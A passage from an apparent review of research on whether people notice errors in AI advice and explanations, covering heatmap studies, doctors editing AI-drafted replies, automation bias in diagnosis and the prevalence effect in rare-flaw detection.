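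Measurements of the heatmaps suggest that a hint could also lead people to reject sound models. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using an index on which 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity and more than 0.75 means high similarity. For the hand X-rays, heatmaps from faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81, but those from sound models, which made no use of the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A person who has learned to suspect the tag may see it highlighted in a sound model's heatmap too. For the blurred background, even the faulty models' heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so an informed person had little to see.

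Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that similarity scores of this kind are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of display. They trained a second AI system to classify the model behind a display as faulty or sound. If it did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, the display probably contained no useful information. For each false cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes. The second system was trained on displays from 70 models of each type and tested on displays from the other 60 models.

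It did much better than guessing. From heatmaps it was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones. Concept displays were less informative, at 57% to 74%. With the three-dimensional shapes it was almost always right even about pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have shown a person that the model was flawed.

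This changes the explanation for the failures in the user study, but not the practical conclusion. People may have missed the false cues because they couldn't read the displays, rather than because the displays contained nothing to find. But no people took part in the reply's experiments, and the second system had far more guidance than a user who wonders whether something is wrong with a model. Nobody named the cue for the system, but it learned from the displays of 140 models, each labeled as faulty or not, and every faulty model relied on the same cue that the system later had to detect.

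### Telling people where an AI fails

Developers who know an AI's weak spots can describe them to its users. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people. Each person classified 30 hotel reviews (as real or fake), satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, and others saw labels from a simulated AI, without explanations.

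The AI was wrong on 8 of the 30 items (27%). Seven of these errors were in two groups of five items, such as short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker, and one was among the other 20. Some of the people who saw AI labels also saw a notice on each of these ten difficult items saying, for example, that the AI was right only 20% of the time for that type. This is level 5. Everyone who saw AI labels had heard that the AI was 90% accurate overall, so the comparison shows what a specific description adds to a general accuracy figure, which in this case was flattering.

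People given notices did better than people working alone by about 14 points on the reviews and 8 on the birds, with no reliable difference on the satellite images. But in no task did they reliably beat people who saw the AI's labels without notices, so these gains are weak evidence that the notices themselves helped. The clearest evidence comes from the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's labels did worse than people working alone, and the notices removed this disadvantage. The people who saw only the labels could evidently tell the two species apart, but had trusted the AI instead of looking.

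The notices made no reliable difference to accuracy on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think this was because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to overrule it. People working alone got only 56% of the reviews right, barely better than guessing. But using the notice didn't require any skill at judging reviews. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right about a type of review only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. People apparently didn't use the notice this way. On the satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and those with the AI corrected its errors without needing the notices.

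On the 20 items that carried no notice, people seemed to rely more on the AI if they had seen notices on other items, which the researchers had not expected. On ordinary reviews, labels raised accuracy by about 14 points over working alone, and labels with notices raised it by about 21. The study did not establish a reliable difference between the two AI groups on these items, so this may be due to chance. If the difference is real, people may have taken the absence of a notice as a sign that they could trust the AI. That would have helped them in this experiment, where the AI was right on 19 of the 20 items.

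### When a specific hint helps, and what it can hide

Hints worked best in these experiments when people were able to make the check but weren't making it. That was true of the woodpeckers, and probably of the apartments, since it's easy to see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. With the satellite images, people were already checking, so the notices added little.

The content of a hint matters more when people lack the knowledge to check an explanation. "This tutor is often wrong about p-values" would at best prompt a student to check her textbook. "This tutor often confuses the p-value with the probability that the null hypothesis is true" also gives her the knowledge she was missing, so she could catch the false definition without a textbook. The notices on hotel reviews were like the first hint, because they gave an accuracy rate but no way to recognise a fake. No experiment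 here compared the two kinds of hint, so this remains a plausible reading of the results.

A hint about one kind of flaw may also make people less careful about the rest. We can't tell from the apartment experiment whether this happens, because its reported results on the message cover only the apartments shown with it. Cabrera and colleagues' results on unmarked items are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

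Suppose a student catches 40% of the tutor's flaws without a hint. After a hint about p-values she catches 80% of the flaws in that topic but only 20% of those elsewhere, because she now assumes that the other topics are safe. If five of ten flaws concern p-values, she catches five in total instead of four. If only two do, she catches about three. In general, when the hint covers a share *c* of all the flaws, she catches more in total only if

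*c* × (gain where the hint points) > (1 − *c*) × (loss elsewhere).

With a gain of 40 points and a loss of 20, the hint has to cover more than a third of the flaws for a net gain. To work out *c*, a developer has to estimate how many failures it hasn't found as well as count those it has.

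## How often do people notice flaws in AI output when errors are not mentioned?

A developer can only give hints about failures that someone has already found. People encounter the remaining flaws without a hint, and often without a warning or a request to search, while they are busy with something else. Few experiments recreate this situation exactly. In most experiments, researchers asked people to judge the output (level 2). In the rest, researchers had to infer from people's decisions whether those people had noticed anything. Where researchers could count detected flaws, people usually caught fewer than half.

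### Checking advice against a list of requirements

Zheng and colleagues recorded what people accepted, what they wrote and what they later said they had noticed, which lets us compare three measures of detection for the same flaws. Each of their 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds for cycling or arranging a group dinner. The procedure for each decision was as follows:

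1. The participant read a brief with three requirements. The earbuds, for example, had to let outside sound through, come from a shop that accepts returns of opened earbuds for at least 30 days, and charge by USB-C.
2. The participant sent a prewritten request to an AI assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.
3. A response of about 200 words appeared, with one paragraph on each part of the decision. The brief stayed on the screen beside it.
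4. The participant either chose to use the response unchanged or marked the paragraphs that needed changing and wrote a request to the assistant about them.

The researchers made two of the three responses violate one requirement each. One recommended earbuds with sealed tips and noise cancelling to a cyclist who needed to hear traffic. After the last decision, the researchers explained both violations and asked participants whether they had noticed them.

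Although its instructions never mentioned errors, this level 2 task didn't measure spontaneous noticing, because participants had a list of requirements and knew they should use it. Someone shopping at home may have similar requirements in mind, but nobody asks her to go through them one by one. However, she has more reason to be careful because she will use the earbuds she buys, whereas the participants stood to gain only a promised £0.20 for careful answers. Ordinary users might therefore notice flaws more often than the participants did.

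Participants who received the recommendation straight away named the breach in writing for 38% of the flawed responses, and later said they had noticed it in 50%. They accepted 39% of the flawed responses unchanged. For the remaining 23%, they asked for some change without naming the breach, for instance because they preferred another option or wanted more information.

The type of flaw probably mattered a great deal. Participants in the pilot could find the breach of a requirement by comparing the response with the brief, but they had to check a supporting source to find the factual error, which only one of the 21 identified. In the main experiment, where every paragraph had a link to its source, people who received the recommendation straight away opened at least one source for 46% of the responses.

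At the end of the study, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI. Yet across both groups, participants had named only about a third of the breaches. Both can be true, since people may check often and still miss things, or check more carefully when the decision is real. But this makes it risky to estimate how often people notice flaws without being warned by asking them how much they check.

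### When the assistant asks questions first

Being asked about their preferences made people less critical of the answer that followed. The questions were about matters of taste, such as whether the participant would rather install a smart lock herself or have someone else do it, and none were about the requirements.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
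| Sound responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sound paragraphs marked for change | 19% | 12% |
| Flawed paragraphs marked for change | 43% | 34% |
| Breach named in writing | 38% | 30% |
| Breach noticed, by people's later account | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. If we count a mark for change as a flag, discernment was 24 points without the questions and 22 points with them. With the questions, people flagged fewer paragraphs of both kinds but told flawed ones from sound ones about equally well. Some of the drop in flags on sound paragraphs was justified, because the assistant had asked people what they wanted and they had less reason to request a different option.

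A comparison within the second group gives clearer evidence that the questions affected detection. The assistant asked about only two of the three parts of each decision. When the breach was in one of those two parts, participants named it in 23% of cases and left the flawed paragraph unchanged in 72%. When it was in the part without a question, they named it in 37% and left the paragraph unchanged in 59%, almost the same as people who got no questions at all (38% and 57%). Detection seems to have fallen only on the topics that people had just discussed with the assistant.

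Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the recommendation may make that part of the decision feel settled. For example, if a participant says she would rather install the lock herself and the assistant recommends that, she may not notice that the mounting bracket will arrive too late. Alternatively, people may skim a paragraph that matches their preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used people's answers in its recommendation.

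Trust in the assistant doesn't explain the result well, because the two groups' trust ratings did not differ reliably. But the participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better, and they felt less need to double-check its plans. Similarly, if an AI tutor asks a student what confuses her before explaining p-values, she might assume the explanation is sound because it addresses her confusion. Nobody has tested this, and a good question could also make her read more closely.

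### Flaws that people meet while working

The study by Liu and colleagues came closer to level 1, because its 77 participants had tasks to complete and nobody asked them to rate the chatbot. The planted errors were mostly in advice and summaries rather than explanations. Participants could check the survival ranking against common sense, the summary against the article, and the travel plan by searching online. But the researchers set time limits that made the chatbot's help necessary, so participants had less time to check its output than many people have at home. The researchers also told participants that their pay might be reduced if they didn't take the tasks seriously.

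The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and window switches to see which behaviours were associated with adopting the chatbot's errors. People who adopted few errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who adopted many tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections, and keep returning to the chatbot's answers.

These are correlations, so they don't show that reading the task carefully protects people. Someone who knows more about a subject may both find the task easier to read and recognise more errors. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of noticing. A traveller who leaves a wrong admission price out of her plan may have spotted the error or may have chosen to visit somewhere else.

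Flawed advice also affects doctors, who have far more relevant knowledge than most people in these experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

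| | Sound advice only | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The trial's main task was close to level 1, since the physicians had to diagnose patients rather than assess ChatGPT. But they had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output, so they had some general preparation for errors. They still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

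The averages probably understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If that group matched the first group's overall accuracy on those three cases, its first-choice diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the flawed cases, about 29 points below the first group's overall accuracy. The 62% is not a detection rate, because some correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the wrong recommendation. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

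Researchers can observe detection more directly when a professional has to edit the AI's text. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The replies mixed advice with some explanation. The doctors were asked to review the drafts, which puts the study at level 2, although the task resembles what many doctors now do every day. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor addressed all four.

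Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Only five recognised the problem in the reply about the child.

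Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each flawed draft but left its error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that a doctor checked the medical content. Edits to the 14 sound drafts can't be counted as false alarms either, because many of them could be stylistic.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible but untested, because the study did not vary the share of flawed drafts. Nine in ten participants said afterwards that they trusted the drafts.

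### When the explanation itself is wrong

In the experiments so far, most of the flaws were in recommendations. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, AI explanations mostly made readers more likely to accept whatever answer the AI gave, although explanations also give readers more material to check, which could help them catch wrong answers.

| What came with the AI's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
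|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| An explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

This experiment was at level 2, and half of the answers were wrong. If we count a rejection as a flag, discernment was negative in the first two rows, meaning people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. With easier questions, people would presumably have rejected more of the wrong answers. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer (28% of the time, compared with 65% when the answer came alone).

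Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, like the one about Brazil's population in the first section. In another, the AI claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. People rejected 30% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of the answers whose explanations were wrong but consistent. Nineteen participants wrote that contradictions had led them to disagree with the AI.

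This is some of the best evidence that people notice flaws in AI explanations without a warning, but the effect was limited. People still accepted seven in ten answers whose explanations implied the opposite. They rejected 27% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, averaged across answers with and without sources, so a self-contradictory explanation was about as persuasive as none. The contradictions also arose naturally in explanations for three particular questions rather than being assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

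Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine. They rejected only one of 34 right answers. Nobody had planted these errors, but people knew their job was to find the correct answer, which is again closest to level 2. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had changed the debut date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, questioned it for three more rounds, and reached the right answer. Such persistence may be less common in private, since people checked sources far more often in these sessions than in the online experiment, perhaps because a researcher was listening.

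An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Three of the four groups saw labels from an AI, all of them correct. One of these groups also saw matching explanations, and another saw explanations that described features of the wrong style. Everyone then classified six more buildings alone.

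| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Label | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Label and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The task is close to level 1, since people classified buildings and nobody asked them to judge the explanations. They had read descriptions of the three styles beforehand and could reopen them at any time, so they could have detected the mismatch. Every explanation in the last group was flawed. Spitzer and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed, so we can only infer this from what people learned.

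The loss of learning is less certain than the term "misinformation effect" might suggest. The difference between 63.3% and 72.5% (p = 0.085) counts as statistically significant only because the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well afterwards as those who had seen only labels, so the explanations may have taught them nothing rather than misled them. Participants' own descriptions of the styles, which an LLM scored for correctness, are slightly better evidence of harm. The wrong-explanation group averaged 54.6% and the label-only group 62.4%.

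Some people probably missed the mismatch, because the two groups should have described the styles equally well if everyone had noticed it and ignored the explanations. Others may have noticed it but still remembered the wrong features later, as people did with withdrawn news reports in Ecker and colleagues' experiments. Average trust in the AI was also almost the same with wrong explanations (47%) as with right ones (49%), though people who thought the labels were good might have trusted the AI despite a strange explanation.

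Learners seem to notice more flaws when they partly know the subject. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 people twelve maths problems on a tutoring platform. Three groups received LLM-written feedback explaining how to solve each problem, with errors in none, half or all cases, and a fourth group received no feedback. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those who already knew more maths were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. The study is level 2 because it asked for these ratings, although people may have been reading at level 1 until they were asked. Average ratings don't give a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

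Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got no feedback, spent more time on the problems, and reported more confusion. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. This is possible, but learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no reliable improvement, which is hard to explain if errors stimulate learning. Perhaps learners who kept finding errors stopped trusting the feedback and worked the problems out themselves, while the others couldn't tell which half to believe.

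By contrast, the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study, many of them new to the subject, had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error even at level 4. People who can already solve part of a maths problem have an advantage because they can compare the feedback with their own working.

### Who notices, and which flaws?

Expertise helps in radiology as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings, without explanations, that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The task resembles level 1 because the radiologists were asked to rate the mammograms, not the AI.

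| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating, right suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. But even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures don't show how often radiologists noticed the error, because a radiologist may reject a suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

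Knowledge therefore helps but is not enough. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study knew what diabetic ketoacidosis is, and most of them still let through the reply about a stomach bug. This error was largely an omission. A reader who checks each sentence of the draft may find nothing obviously false, and has to return to the patient's message and ask what the reply should have covered to see the problem. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also had to return to the brief, because a paragraph recommending a lock with a two-week delivery time could be accurate.

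The flaws that people noticed more easily usually conflicted with something close at hand. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the contradictory figures were in the same short explanation, and in Zheng and colleagues' pilot, the requirement was easier to consult than the source. But closeness alone can't explain the differences. At least 13 of 20 doctors missed a misspelled drug name in the draft itself. People also missed more breaches in the parts of a recommendation that the assistant had asked them about. They had just been thinking about those parts, but in terms of their preferences rather than the requirements.

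### Accepting a flaw after noticing it

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study sometimes noticed a breach and left it in place, yet researchers often treat acceptance of a wrong answer as proof that people noticed nothing. The table shows how often participants left a breach they had noticed, across all 360 flawed responses. The last column is calculated from the study's percentages.

| What people said afterwards | Flawed responses | Flawed paragraph left unchanged |
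|---|---|---|
| Had noticed the breach | 162 | about 39 |
| Had suspected a problem | 84 | about 76 |
| Had noticed nothing | 114 | about 105 |

People left about 220 flawed paragraphs unchanged, and in just over half of these cases they later said they had noticed the breach or suspected a problem. Some of these reports may be hindsight, but even excluding suspicions, people said they had noticed the specific breach in about 18% of the unchanged paragraphs.

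They could have had several reasons for doing so. Participants who marked a paragraph then had to write a request about it, whereas accepting the whole response took one click. Some may have decided that a late delivery didn't matter for a lock they would never install. Others may have sensed that something was wrong but been unable to say what, which would have made it hard to write a request. The first two reasons would matter less in a real purchase, but the third would still apply.

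People may also accept an AI's answer without ever doubting it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe "cognitive surrender", in which people let an AI's answer replace their own reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which occurred even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Using advice to answer a question is a level 1 task as long as nobody mentions errors or asks people to judge the advice.

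This effect could arise because the advice makes people unaware that they don't know the answer, or because they remain unsure but give the AI's answer since it seems better than none. If they remain unsure, a follow-up question could bring out their doubt. In either case, the incentive did not solve the problem, which fits the small effect of payment on the Moses illusion. Even when paid to be right, someone who thinks the AI probably knows better may see following it as the best way to earn the money.

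Rejecting an answer doesn't prove that someone found a flaw either. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 people wrote that they had disagreed with the AI when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources. They were reacting to how the response looked, and would have rejected a right answer for the same reason. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, where the AI's label was always correct, people with wrong explanations chose a style other than the AI's 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those with right explanations. Some of them may well have noticed that the explanation didn't fit the building. If so, they drew the wrong conclusion from a real flaw, and a study that scored only final answers would have counted their detection as a mistake.

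## Do warnings still work when flaws are rare and use is routine?

In most of the experiments so far, a third to two thirds of the items were flawed, and few people worked for more than an hour. Someone who uses an AI tutor every week may read hundreds of replies between one flaw and the next, each with the same disclaimer under it. People might notice a smaller share of the flaws in those conditions, and a warning that helped in the laboratory might stop helping.

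### How rare are errors in AI tutoring?

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a count of the errors that an AI tutor made in five UK secondary schools. On Eedi, an online maths platform, Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to help some pupils aged 13 to 15 who had got a question wrong. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it (level 2). The tutors approved 74% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the other 926, flagged anything false (level 4), and found five factual errors.

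That is 1.4 errors per 1,000 messages, which the team rounds to 0.1%. At the rounded rate and 50 messages a lesson, a pupil with an unsupervised tutor would meet one error in 20 lessons. The unrounded rate gives one in about 14 lessons, though by chance nearly four in ten pupils would meet none in that time. Fifty messages is also a lot, since the trial's sessions averaged no more than eight drafts.

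The true error rate may be higher, because the team looked for errors only in drafts that the tutors had changed, so it missed any false statements in drafts they approved unchanged. If the tutors missed two thirds of the errors, as the doctors did when editing AI-drafted replies to patients, there would have been about 15 errors, and a pupil would meet one every five lessons.

The rate also depends on the subject. LearnLM had the correct answer and a description of the pupil's likely misconception in front of it, which makes errors less likely. Only one of the five errors was mathematical, a wrong highest common factor of 6 and 9. One draft contained a stray foreign word, and the other three got a detail of the conversation wrong, such as which answer the pupil had chosen. Pupils could easily notice that kind of mistake. The LLM feedback on statistics exams described in the first section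 contained errors about 50 times as often, and at that rate a pupil would see three or four errors per lesson.

### Rare targets in visual search

Most of what psychologists know about rare flaws comes from visual search, where people look for an object in a cluttered image. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of images contain one. These experiments are at level 5 because the searchers knew what kind of object to look for.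 They involved neither AI nor explanations.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare. The effect matters in radiology and airport screening because real targets are scarce. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

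People miss more targets when targets are rare. Early work by Wolfe's group suggested that this happens because they demand more evidence before reporting one. They may also stop searching sooner. People who press "absent" on nearly every trial can do so out of habit, before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers who rarely find anything stop thinking about the task.

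People can miss many more flaws simply because they demand more evidence before flagging one. Suppose a student flags 60% of the statistics tutor's flawed explanations and 10% of the sound ones. If she becomes more reluctant to complain, until she flags only 2% of the sound ones, her hit rate falls to 30%. Her *d′* is still about 1.5, so she can tell flawed explanations from sound ones as well as before. A warning could make her more willing to flag explanations again, but she would also flag more sound ones. If she misses flaws because she has stopped looking or is distracted, a warning has to restore her attention instead.

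The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. People got better at finding rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. Rewards for finding rare targets also help, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did.

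### Deepfakes, rare and common

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found no such overall effect. In one of its experiments, 1,006 people each judged whether 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden were fabricated. This task is level 5 because the question names the kind of flaw. The speeches were presented as transcripts, audio, silent video or video with sound. Some people got 4 fabricated speeches and others got 16, but nobody told them how many to expect. They did not learn the right answers until the end.

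The share of fakes had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but when fakes were common, the hit rate was 5.8 points lower and the false alarm rate was 7.2 points lower. People were therefore less likely to call a given speech fake when most speeches were fake, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. In a preprint of the paper, Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect so many fakes and therefore limit how many speeches they call fake.

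This is good evidence that prevalence doesn't affect every task in the same way, but weaker evidence about very rare flaws, because even the lower share was 20%. The task also differed from a luggage search, because people judged one speech at a time instead of looking for a small object among many others. With only 20 speeches and no feedback, they had little chance to learn how common the fakes were. In earlier studies of deepfakes and of the Moses illusion, people did detect fewer flaws when flaws were rarer.

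The question people were asked mattered far more than how many fakes there were. In another experiment by Groh and colleagues, 200 people were told only that they would see material they might find on social media (level 1, with 50% fakes). After each item, they answered the question "What comes to mind?", and the researchers checked whether their answers expressed any suspicion. The table compares them with 302 people who had to say whether each video was fabricated (level 5, with 60% fakes). The figures are for videos with sound, and both groups' videos came from the same set of real speeches and deepfakes.

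| | Asked if it was fabricated | Asked what came to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 72% | 32% |
| False alarm rate | 14% | 6% |
| Discernment | 58 points | 26 points |

The 40-point difference in hit rates is close to a true detection gap because the flaws were the same, although the measures differed. Someone who noticed odd lip movements might have written about the politics instead, so the 32% may be too low. With transcripts, the suspicion rates were only 7% for fabricated speeches and 5% for real ones. AI explanations are usually text too, but a transcript of a made-up speech may contain nothing that shows it is fake, whereas a false definition contradicts a textbook.

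### A single failure in a long session

Researchers have also studied whether people stay alert when a machine has been working well. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, put people in a flight simulation where the automation failed only once in 30 minutes. One group had to steer, manage the fuel and monitor the engines at the same time. Another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple task that involved watching for a visual signal. Monitoring was part of the job, so this is closest to level 4. There was no AI explanation, and the study's summary doesn't report detection rates or false alarms.

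People who had all three flight tasks were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same was true of people doing the simple visual task. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. So attention can slip within half an hour, but it doesn't always. A pupil who solves problems while reading a tutor's messages is more like the people who had all three flight tasks than those who only monitored the engines.

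### Being told about failures and experiencing them

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people learn more from a machine's failures than from a warning about them. Engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm and named the fault but did not explain its diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis against gas flows and tank levels. In every experiment, the researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. This warning is closest to level 4.

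In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), half of the students only heard the warning. The others also saw the aid miss two of ten faults in training. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, but later missed two and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only told | Told and experienced |
|---|---|---|
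| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The analysis included only 23 students, so these percentages are rough, but the first difference is too large to attribute to chance. The warning alone did little until the students had been caught in a mistake once. After that, they did about as well as the others.

Experience helped only with the kind of failure people had experienced. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, the failures in training were wrong diagnoses instead. Students who had experienced these failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. Similarly, a pupil who has seen an AI tutor get a calculation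 wrong might learn to check its calculations but not its definitions.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, cite a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey as evidence that failures in training have the same benefit, and they tested whether it lasts. The aid gave half of their 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it was wrong again. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

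| Correct diagnoses in a row | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to under 5%. Students who had encountered it also kept checking more of the evidence throughout the session, which lasted up to two hours. The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people reliably worse, although the researchers had expected it to. With so few mistakes in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and two hours is short compared with a school year.

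*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the most worrying result for warnings. In its first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that was right 18 times and then wrong once, so about 5% of its diagnoses were flawed. The students seemed to take the warning seriously, since throughout the experiment they looked at more than 90% of the readings needed to check each diagnosis. Yet 18 of them followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of 14 students working without an aid identified the same fault correctly. When the aid was right, students chose the correct repair almost every time, so they must have rejected correct diagnoses very rarely.

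Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. The researchers suspect that the eleven looked at the readings without taking them in. A warning can evidently lead people to keep checking after they have stopped paying attention to the result, so clicks on source links don't necessarily show careful reading.

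*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, goes further and concludes that over-reliance on decision aids "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, but they also show that an early failure can make over-reliance much less common. They don't show whether students who had experienced that failure also rejected more correct diagnoses. Groh and colleagues found some reason to worry about this. In their experiment that didn't mention fakes, people who first saw an obvious deepfake later expressed suspicion of other fakes about 7 points more often and of real speeches about 6 points more often, though only the second increase was statistically significant.

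### The same disclaimer under every reply

The Berlin students heard their warning once or twice. At the error rate in the LearnLM trial, a disclaimer shown under every message would appear under more than 700 messages without flaws for each flawed one.

People tend to respond less to a signal they see repeatedly without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation, and many users dismiss computer security warnings because of it. Chatbot disclaimers probably become less effective with repetition too. But none of the experiments on AI warnings in the earlier sections followed the same people for weeks, so they don't show how quickly a disclaimer loses its effect or how much effect remains.

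Ignoring the disclaimer may also be sensible. If a pupil spent half a minute checking each message, she would spend about six hours checking for each error she met, and she might still miss it. Most pupils could use that time better. Checking is more worthwhile when one error could do serious harm, as with the dose of a medicine, or when the tutor is wrong 7% of the time, since the same checking would then take about seven minutes per error.

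### How far the findings apply to AI explanations

The prevalence effect in visual search is well established, for professionals as well as novices. The evidence that people learn more from a failure than from a warning is weaker. It comes from small experiments with engineering students, although the results broadly agree. Both findings support only a prediction about AI explanations, because no experiment described here made errors in them as rare as one in 100, let alone one in 700.

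The prevalence effect certainly can't carry over at full size. Miss rates in a luggage search can quadruple when targets become rare because people miss few of them when they are common. The doctors who edited AI-drafted replies missed two thirds of the flawed ones even though more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, so their miss rate had little room to rise.

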